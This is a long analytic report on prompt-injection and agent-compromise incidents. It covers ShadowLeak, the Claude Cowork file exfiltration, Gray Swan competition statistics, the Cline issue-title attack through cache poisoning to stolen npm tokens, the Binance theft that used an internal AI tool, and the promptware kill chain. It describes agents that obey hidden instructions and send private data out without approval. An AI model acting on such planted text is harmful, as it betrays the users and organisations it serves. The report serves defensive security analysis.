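A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in 2025 when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in their company's monitoring of its own machines. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

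Microsoft has continued to disclose flaws in Copilot that leak information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 with the same 9.3 rating, which again needed no privileges or user action and had no known exploitation. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists an information disclosure flaw from March 2026 with no known exploit. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* uses the same label and again tells customers they need not act. Information disclosure can have many causes, so these 2026 entries are weak evidence that planted instructions were to blame again.

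A flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks that Anthropic introduced in early 2026, is a much closer match. According to SuperAlign, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a harmless-looking file. Cowork followed them and, without asking the user for explicit approval, sent private data out through a connection allowed by its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain what a program does. The attack used a file instead of an email and an allowed connection instead of the Teams service, but the design fault was the same.

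In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary on Aim Labs' findings, the software developer Willison calls this fault the "lethal trifecta", in which a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. He had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. The combination recurs because each part is useful. For example, an email assistant needs to read outside email.

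### How often agents follow planted instructions

Aim Labs showed that an attack could succeed with one carefully written email. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to measure how often such attacks succeed, with help from AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

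Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The participant could write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. To win, the participant usually had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action without giving any sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an automated judge scored the reply.

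Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

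Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to agents that reason before acting.

The rates understate the danger in another respect, because most attempts came from people still searching for wording that worked, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

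Those models date from 2025. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now publish their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported these figures from them:

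| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
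| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Attacks through tools and outside content | 2.9% to 3.8% | TechRepublic |

The Claude results show real progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some situations. The results for Opus 4.6 are a good reason not to rely on one number per model, since it resisted every attack in one setting and failed most of the time in another.

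Companies are harder to compare with one another because they use different tests and count success differently. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three versions, failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through the chat. It failed on 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how EchoLeak worked. A company that looked only at the first figure would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

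### Why a low rate can still be high over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 0.5% per attempt, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker has a 50% chance after 139 attempts and a 99.3% chance after 1,000. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day.

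Real attempts are not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had separately had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a cumulative success rate of 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but they needed 200. Attackers probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The competition results are consistent with this, since nobody beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

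Repeated attempts against one well-protected agent are therefore less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But this offers little reassurance to a company that doesn't know whether its own agent is weak. An attacker who can choose among many companies can move on from those with well-protected agents. Successes in the competition kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ways in.

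Attack outcomes are also not independent across companies that use the same assistant, and this is more dangerous. If a thousand companies run the same version of Copilot and receive the same email, the attack will tend to succeed at most of them or fail at most of them. An average success rate of 0.5% across all the emails people have tried therefore gives little protection against an email that works.

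An agent can also follow a planted instruction without completing the attack. Shahriar and colleagues cite WASP, a test of web agents, in which planted instructions diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but attackers fully achieved their goals in at most 17%. WASP calls this gap "security by incompetence", because the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. This protection is likely to shrink as agents get better at finishing tasks.

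## Cline, 2026: an issue title directs a bot in a software build system

Researchers found EchoLeak before any known attacker used it, but Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, was attacked. In early 2026 someone stole one of the developers' publishing credentials, apparently by planting instructions for an AI bot in the title of a bug report. On 17 February an unknown person used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who downloaded it.

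The bot had no permission to publish, so the attacker had to move from the bot to another part of Cline's build system. The case is therefore a good test of Reco's claim that a compromised agent lets an attacker skip every stage.

### A bot that would run commands for anyone

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow that started a bot whenever somebody opened an issue. The bot was Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.5. It triaged each issue by reading it, looking through the code and writing a first response.

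*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the security researcher who found the flaw, reproduces the bot's configuration. Any GitHub user could trigger the bot, which could edit files, fetch web pages and run any shell command on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job. The workflow also pasted each issue's title directly into the bot's instructions.

The developers had restricted the bot in other ways. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key used to pay for its use of Claude. Someone reviewing its GitHub permissions would probably have thought it fairly harmless. Cline later concluded that it had in effect given every GitHub user a shell.

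### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

In the attack Khan describes, the issue title looks like an error message and contains an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seems to belong to Cline's own repository, but the code comes from the attacker. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes code in someone's copy of a repository reachable through the original repository's address. The bot installs the package with npm, the standard tool for JavaScript packages, which automatically runs any installation script, so the model has no chance to inspect the script first. Once the script is running, the attacker no longer needs the model.

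That code can reach other workflows through the build cache, where GitHub keeps files for later jobs to reuse. Every workflow on a repository's main branch could read from and write to the same cache, whatever its other permissions. A workflow could not overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until the real entries were deleted, then store altered files under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted the excess only once a day, which made the attack much harder. It now does so immediately, so an attacker could finish within minutes.

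Another workflow published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. It took some of its files from the cache, so it would run whatever the attacker had put there. It also held three publishing tokens, one each for npm's public package registry and two marketplaces for code editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

These nightly tokens gave the same access as production tokens. Both marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline published its test and production extensions under the same identity. The npm token covered only one package, but Cline used it for both kinds of release. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but a thief with a token could publish directly without approval. Cline had recently announced five million installs, and a malicious extension would have reached every developer with automatic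 updates on.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Claude key, and the bot ran his code in every attempt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his statement that he did not conduct overt testing on the real repository. He based his account of the later steps on Cline's workflow files and his experience with the cache technique elsewhere. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), he had described the technique as lateral movement between workflows, and he had since released Cacheract, a tool that automates it.

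Khan could rebuild the bot almost exactly because Cline's workflow file was public, as such files often are in open-source projects. His copy was public too, and somebody seems to have been watching it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports deleted records recovered from an archive of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the "i" in "github", copied Cline's repository on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue on the real repository with a title modelled on Khan's tests. Within about five minutes the attacker had closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The account went on opening and closing test issues until 31 January, more than a week before Khan published anything.

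Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract. He could not confirm that the intruder had come in through the bot, though he thought it the most obvious route. Bargury could not recover the script that the attacker's package ran. The middle of the attack is therefore a reconstruction. The evidence for it is fairly strong, because the planted title, the failed builds and the later use of an npm token match steps in Khan's chain and occurred in the same order.

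Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot the same day. Whoever published the altered package on 17 February was therefore using a token stolen earlier, although Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

Bargury believes glthub-actions was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. The account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic the day before, and the altered Cline package did little harm. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the publisher's identity and aims were unclear. Only circumstantial evidence connects the person who opened the issue to the person who published the package.

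### The stages that remained

Reco's list of six stages shows how much the bot did for the attacker and how much it left undone.

| Stage | What the bot provided | What the attacker still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | It ran commands for anyone who opened an issue | Write a title that the model would obey |
| Persistence | Nothing; its machine was temporary | Leave files in the cache, then keep a stolen token |
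| Reconnaissance | Nothing; the workflow files were public | Read the files, or copy Khan's tests |
| Lateral movement | A machine that could write to the shared cache | Replace the cached files and wait for the nightly release |
| Privilege escalation | No right to publish | Take the tokens from the nightly workflow |
| Exfiltration | An internet connection | Send the tokens to an outside server |

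Reco's argument applies to agents whose permissions already cover what the attacker wants. Cline's bot made entry much easier, but its permissions were far too limited for publishing, so the attacker still needed lateral movement and credential theft.

Other attackers have reached publishing credentials without an agent. Snyk compares the case to a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an AI software project, in which attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow to publish malicious packages. In May 2026 an attacker used a similar cache technique against TanStack, a set of web development tools, but got in through a pull request (a proposed code change). SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* points out that the job that handled the pull request could write to the cache even with read-only permissions, because GitHub's permission settings did not cover the cache.

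The extra stages gave Cline several chances to notice the attack: a strange issue on a public page, further test issues over the next few days and a run of failed nightly builds. The attacker's repeated attempts left traces, as David C had expected, but Cline did not act on them. A longer chain helps a defender only if someone is watching for such traces, and these stages took the attacker little effort because a public tool automated the cache work.

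GitHub has since made this kind of lateral movement harder. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a June change that stops a workflow from writing to the main branch's cache if outsiders can trigger the event that started it. GitHub also began letting organisations set rules on who can trigger workflows. The cache change protects projects whether or not they use AI, and it would still help even if a model obeyed every planted instruction.

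### Five weeks of missed reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. The only reply he received was a ticket number that looked automatic. The attacker opened their first known issue almost four weeks after Khan's first report, so Cline could have prevented the attack by switching off the bot during those weeks.

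Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the bot's workflows and started replacing its credentials. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handled publishing credentials.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and he passed the warning on. On 11 February Cline told him it had revoked all the old tokens and found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the stolen one.

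Cline now tests whether the old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. It told Khan that its slow response to his first report was unacceptable, and it is setting up a formal process for handling security reports.

### How outsiders spotted the altered release

The altered package, cline@2.3.0, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. Its monitoring system detected that a user account had published the package by hand, whereas earlier releases had come from GitHub's automated system. The package also lacked the usual provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build job behind a release. Another security company, Endor Labs, detected the altered package by comparing it with the previous version.

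Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC, almost eight hours after the bad one. Cline deprecated the bad version seven minutes later, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). By then the package had about 4,000 downloads. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the preceding 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The early detection therefore seems to have protected few people, because most users had no connection to the companies that raised the alarm. Cline's post-mortem does not record when its staff learned of the release.

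The attacker had changed only the package's settings file, adding a script to install OpenClaw. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold because it runs in the background with broad access to the machine. Plate considered the impact low because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Microsoft saw only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The advisory also rates the incident as low severity, which is fair for what happened but reflects little of what the attacker could have done with the same token.

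Cline audited every release from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version. It has removed the triage bot, and any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

Cline also now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials. Under this method, which npm calls trusted publishing, GitHub confirms which workflow is running and npm accepts a temporary token instead of a stored one. Plate found that Cline had set up trusted publishing before the altered release but had apparently left the older method switched on, which is why the stolen token worked.

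Short-lived credentials would have stopped someone from using a token two weeks after stealing it. They offer less protection against an attacker whose code is already running in the release workflow, since that code might request a temporary token and publish at once. Such a release could also come from the usual account with a valid attestation, so two of StepSecurity's warning signs would be missing. Removing the cache from release workflows therefore matters at least as much as using short-lived credentials. Trusted publishing has also had flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one that came to light in October.

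### Agents in other build systems

Many other projects run agents in their build systems. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned the Claude component Cline had used. Most of these may not be open to strangers, because the component can limit who triggers it. Cline had chosen to let anyone trigger it.

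Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. An attacker could exploit 429 of those through the title or text of an issue. Only 103 resembled Cline's bot, where outside text could directly steer an agent with tools. In most of the others, a model wrote an answer and an ordinary script then acted on it. Wang and colleagues analysed the workflow files and did not attack the live projects, so some of these flaws may be harder to exploit in practice.

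Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on nine models in temporary GitHub repositories that they created. Most of the models ignored instructions in the text of issues and pull requests, and none of the three Claude models followed them. Opus 4.5 had followed Khan's instructions every time, but Isbarov and colleagues did not test that model, and their attacks differed from his. They also ran each attack only five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

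The models did much worse when the instructions came in a configuration file. Many coding agents look for a file where the project's owner can leave guidance, and an outsider can add or change that file in a pull request. The agent may then load the outsider's version as if the owner had written it. Seven of the nine models followed the instructions in both attacks that used this method, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them.

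A real attacker tried the same thing within days of the altered Cline release. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that hackerbot-claw, an account describing itself as an autonomous AI agent, ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted in late February. One target used Claude Code to review pull requests, so the attacker replaced its configuration file with malicious instructions. Pillar Security found that Claude detected and refused them within 82 seconds.

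Taking away the shell, as Cline plans to do for any future bot, would have blocked the first step of Khan's chain, but it does not make a bot safe for every job. When Isbarov and colleagues restricted the tools of bots that review code, five of their nine attacks still worked, and in four of those the bot overlooked a malicious change. An attacker who can get a malicious change past the bot may not need to steal a publishing token, because a maintainer who trusts the review might add the code to the next release.

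## Binance, 2026: intruders use a company's internal AI tool to reach other staff

The thieves who robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, got in by fooling an employee, then used one of the company's own AI tools to reach the computers of two of his colleagues. Nine days later, on 29 October 2026, they stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it. At Cline, the AI system was instead the way in, and the outsider then needed another way to reach the publishing tokens.

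Binance published an incident report on X on 3 November. It describes the break-in and the theft in some detail, but much less is public about the AI tool.

### From a tampered download to the wallets

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the report. It uses Binance's labels for the three employees involved, Engineers A, B and C.

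Engineer A helped run the systems behind Binance's wallets. According to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, he searched online in June for a popular AI coding tool and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program Mac developers use to install other software. Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

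In September somebody posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a job site, after seeing on his profile that he worked at Binance. In the first interview, a supposed HR representative shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. Near the end of the second, the interviewer told him to download an assignment, a code repository, to his work computer. The repository ran malicious code while he was setting it up. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected to a server that the attackers controlled. B's security software did not detect it. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the attackers also removed traces of how they had got in.

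On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineer A and Engineer C, who both worked on wallets. On A's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

On 29 October they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against Binance's wallet-signing service. Every cryptocurrency transfer needs a signature made with the wallet's private key, and this service supplies the signatures. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys, because they could get the service to sign transfers. The service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It is less clear how they got the service to sign, since the report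 mentions only an "advanced transaction-authorisation method".

Reports also differ on how many computers the attackers compromised. Binance's first statement mentioned one laptop, belonging to a DevOps engineer (someone who deploys and runs software), a description that fits Engineer A. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports two compromised computers and a third used for the theft. Muncaster's timeline includes four: A's original computer, B's, A's replacement computer and C's.

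### Four minutes, four hours or five months

Press accounts give very different lengths for the attack, mostly because they measure different parts of it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers spent five months gaining access. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) says they stole the funds "in minutes", while Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) says unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

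| Duration | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Four to five months | Engineer A's download in June to the theft |
| One to two months | Engineer B's fake interview in September to the theft |
| Nine days | Use of the AI tool on 20 October to the theft |
| 2 hours 41 minutes | Preparations on Engineer C's computer, from 17:15 to 19:56 on 29 October |
| Four minutes | The first transfers of the currency XRP, from 20:05 to 20:09 UTC |
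| Nearly four hours | All the unauthorised withdrawals |

In those four minutes, 233.46 million XRP left five of Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets that an exchange uses for everyday payments. Greig puts the first transactions, in various currencies, at almost $400 million, only about 6% of the total. The attackers then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and made some 50 further transactions by other means, so "in minutes" accurately describes only the start of the theft.

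The total is fairly reliable because it doesn't depend on Binance's word. *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains, and blockchain records are public.

### What is known about the AI tool

Very little is known about the tool except that it was internal, the attackers could reach it from Engineer B's computer, and they used it in taking over two other computers. The detailed accounts of Binance's report don't name the tool or the model behind it, or say what it was for, which employees could use it, which systems it could reach or whether a person had to approve its actions. They also don't explain how the attackers went from accessing one engineer's computer to controlling two more, which is the most important step here.

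The tool may not have been an agent. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and Muncaster writes that they used the tool to compromise the other machines. That description fits a tool that could take actions, or at least deliver files to other people, better than a chatbot that could only answer questions. But such a chatbot might still have told the attackers where to find something useful.

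If the tool was an agent, any of the four ways of acting through one could explain what happened. Perhaps the attackers gave it orders as Engineer B, and it had permission to run commands or install software on his colleagues' computers. Or they may have altered something the engineers shared, such as an add-on or a configuration file, which then ran on A's and C's computers when they used the tool. They could also have planted instructions in material the tool read for A and C, or found a credential it stored.

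These explanations point to different mistakes. If the tool accepted commands from B's account and could control other people's computers, Binance had given it far too much authority, or had let too many employees use that authority. If the attackers altered a shared component, the tool may have had no special permissions. Binance's mistake would then have been to let one engineer change software that others ran, and the attackers would have used A's and C's own permissions to do the damage.

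Binance's use of the word "compromised" slightly favours tampering, because attackers who only gave orders as B would not have needed to compromise the tool. But people often use the word for anything an intruder has touched. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which might suggest that the old controls were too loose. This is also weak evidence, because Binance says it rebuilt or replaced every system in the attackers' path.

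Some accounts give the tool a larger role than the timeline supports. Constantin's article opens by saying the attackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but according to the article's own timeline, they used it to reach two developers' systems and used stolen credentials against the wallets. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) rightly notes that the report does not show an AI planning or carrying out the theft by itself.

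Independent investigators may fill some of these gaps. Binance has hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). No findings appear to be public as of early December, so nearly everything known about events inside the company comes from Binance.

### One stage out of six

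The attack on Engineer B follows the 2011 kill chain almost exactly. The attackers researched him, packed malware into a coding exercise and delivered it during an interview. When he ran the exercise, the malware installed itself inside a development tool and connected to their server. The attackers used the AI tool only in the seventh stage, where Hutchins and colleagues had placed lateral movement.

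Of the six stages on Reco's list, the AI tool clearly helped with one, reaching other staff. The attackers gained initial access by ordinary deception, in June and again in September. They kept their foothold with malware and did at least some reconnaissance in June. The token from A's computer gave them the higher permissions they needed, and the signing service let them move the money out. They might also have used the AI tool to look for information, but nobody has publicly reported that they did.

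At Binance, the attackers used the tool to move laterally, whereas Reco argued that a compromised agent makes lateral movement unnecessary. The tool seems to have taken them only as far as the engineers' computers. If it could have reached the wallet system directly, they probably wouldn't have needed A's token or spent more than two and a half hours on C's computer.

An agent can therefore matter in a threat model even if no outsider can send it a message and it has no access to anything valuable. A reviewer who checked only whether strangers could plant instructions in Binance's tool, or whether the tool could move money, might have approved it. The reviewer would also have had to ask what an intruder on any one employee's computer could do with the tool, and whose computers it could affect.

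The attackers needed many steps, but this gave Binance little protection. They compromised four computers, and Binance is known to have detected only the first before the theft. Its chances of detecting the later steps were probably strongly dependent on one another.

### The June clean-up and the October response

The attackers used a token belonging to A, the engineer whose credentials Binance had reset after the June infection. Binance says it reset all of the related credentials, and in Muncaster's account the attackers found the token only after taking over A's computer in October. A needed permission to deploy software, so he may well have received a new token with his new computer, which would mean that the clean-up had not missed an old one, as happened at Cline. Binance has apparently not said when it issued the token or how long it was valid.

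If the token was new, a more thorough reset in June would not have stopped the theft. The attackers needed only one engineer's token, used from another engineer's computer, to put a program where it could request signatures for billions of dollars. Binance has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. It would help to know whether the old controls limited transfer size or required a second person's approval, and if so, how the attackers got past them.

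A reset could not erase what the attackers had learned in June about A's job and colleagues. This knowledge probably helped them choose A and C as targets once they were on B's computer. Replacing an infected computer removes the malware, but its user and the people around them remain known targets. Binance could have watched the wallet team's computers more closely from then on, but whether it did is not public.

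Binance also says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts in 2026. If one or two others got through, it blocked at least 96% of attempts and still had intruders inside the company. A company that faces dozens of capable attempts a year has to assume that one will succeed, so limiting what an intruder can do from a single laptop matters as much as keeping intruders out.

Greig reports that the first large transfers on 29 October alerted Binance, which began to investigate, and that the $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after that. Binance says it lost valuable time because it had to work out special procedures during the attack for revoking access and authorisations. Losses averaged about $26 million a minute over four hours, so a rehearsed way to cut off the signing service could have saved a great deal of money. Cloudflare had no chance to limit its losses this way, because its data was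 gone within minutes.

Binance suspended withdrawals and asked other platforms to freeze what they could. It put the frozen amount at about $3 billion on 30 October and about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by 3 November. Makhana Mornings notes that the later figure still depends on reconciliation and market prices, which may explain the drop, and that freezing assets does not mean they have been returned. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic found that the thieves moved the rest through some 12,000 wallets in about 40,000 transactions, reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Binance has promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money.

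### Would another tool have served as well?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he points out that the attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks too few people have asked what hackers can do with the AI their victims already run, despite years of asking what hackers can do with AI in general.

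Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews. That doesn't obviously bias his view of the AI tool, and some of his advice doesn't require any product. He recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine. He also wants companies to promise not to punish employees who report that they ran something dangerous while interviewing elsewhere, because without that promise they have a good reason to keep quiet.

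He is right about the ordinary steps, and his list helps correct headlines about hackers turning Binance's AI into a weapon. He also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of the victim's own AI. That may be true by the amount stolen, but an attacker had apparently used Cline's own bot against it about nine months earlier, so the idea was not new in October.

The AI step in his claim is harder to assess, because the attackers may not have needed a model for that either. Many companies run software that lets administrators install programs and execute commands on employees' computers remotely. Intruders have abused such software for years, and ATT&CK lists the abuse of software deployment tools as a lateral movement technique. If the attackers merely told Binance's tool to run a command on two computers, any of these products would have done the same.

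The intruders would first have needed access to such software, though, and companies usually restrict it to a few administrators. Nothing suggests that Engineer B was one of them. An AI tool meant to help everyone may be open to every engineer while holding permissions that previously belonged only to administrators. If Binance's tool was like this, the AI mattered because it was why an ordinary engineer's laptop could control other people's computers. The model's intelligence would have mattered little, since a conventional program with the same permissions and users would have been just as dangerous.

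A model would have mattered more if the attackers relied on its judgement, for example by asking it which colleagues could deploy wallet software or having it find a way onto their machines. There is no public evidence that they did.

The intruders might still have succeeded without the tool. They had at least 20 days on B's computer before they used the tool, and could have sent A and C an infected file from a colleague they trusted, or altered code that the engineers shared. Either approach would have required someone to open or run something, so it might have failed or raised suspicion. The tool probably made the attack faster and quieter, but judging whether it made the attack possible would require knowing what it was allowed to do.

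## Attack chains rewritten for agents: promptware and OpenClaw

The four incidents only partly fit the older attack models, and in 2026 several groups of researchers rewrote the kill chain for agents. One group treats planted instructions as malware. Another worked from several hundred reported flaws in OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. A third follows the steps an agent takes to reach a decision.

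### The seven stages of promptware

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, define promptware as any input, whether text, image or audio, that someone gives to a language-model application in order to misuse the application's permissions. They object to calling every such attack "prompt injection", because planting the instruction is only the first step. Their first version had five stages. The current one has seven, because they added reconnaissance and separated command and control from persistence:

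1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context. In "Invitation Is All You Need", a demonstration against Google Assistant, it arrived in the title of a calendar invitation. The matching defences filter incoming text, fix the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside, or give untrusted content to a separate model.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, which is usually called jailbreaking. Morris II, an experimental email worm, did this by asking the model to play a role. Developers can train the model on hostile prompts, reword incoming text so that carefully crafted phrases stop working, or require several models to agree before acting.
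3. Reconnaissance: the planted text gets the model to work out which files, tools and connected services it can reach. Researchers first demonstrated this in August 2024. Nassi and colleagues found no defence for this stage.
4. Persistence: the instruction outlasts the exchange that brought it in, for example because it sits in a stored email or in the agent's long-term memory. Defences include asking the user before the agent saves a memory, cleaning stored documents and regularly resetting the system.
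5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker. In October 2024 a researcher planted a memory in ChatGPT that sent it to GitHub pages for instructions. This stage has no defences of its own, but filters on incoming text may also catch the new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, agents or people. Morris II copied itself into the emails that an assistant drafted, and the calendar invitation got Google Assistant to open Zoom. Defenders can look for outputs that repeat their inputs, limit the agent to the tools it needs for the current step, or isolate sensitive data from the model.
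7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for. The calendar attack streamed video of the victim. Defences include sandboxes, fixed rules on tool use, checks that each action matches the user's request, and decoy data that reveals a theft.

Nassi and colleagues assess 21 kinds of defence. Eight address the first two stages and only three address lateral movement. They also find that every defence that prevents an attack, rather than making it less likely, noticeably restricts what the agent can do.

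The security vendor Kodem, in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, welcomes the model but thinks it relies too much on the comparison with malware and includes too little about system design. The table of 21 defences partly addresses this criticism, since many of them are changes to an application's structure. The comparison with malware is a bigger problem, particularly in the second stage.

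### Reconnaissance after access

In the 2011 kill chain, reconnaissance came first because the attacker had to choose a victim and find something that person would open. Nassi and colleagues put it third in their version. An instruction planted on a website may reach an agent whose maker and tools the attacker does not know, so it can be useful to have the agent examine its own environment. In an essay on that version, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) add that this reconnaissance depends entirely on the language model's ability to reason about its context.

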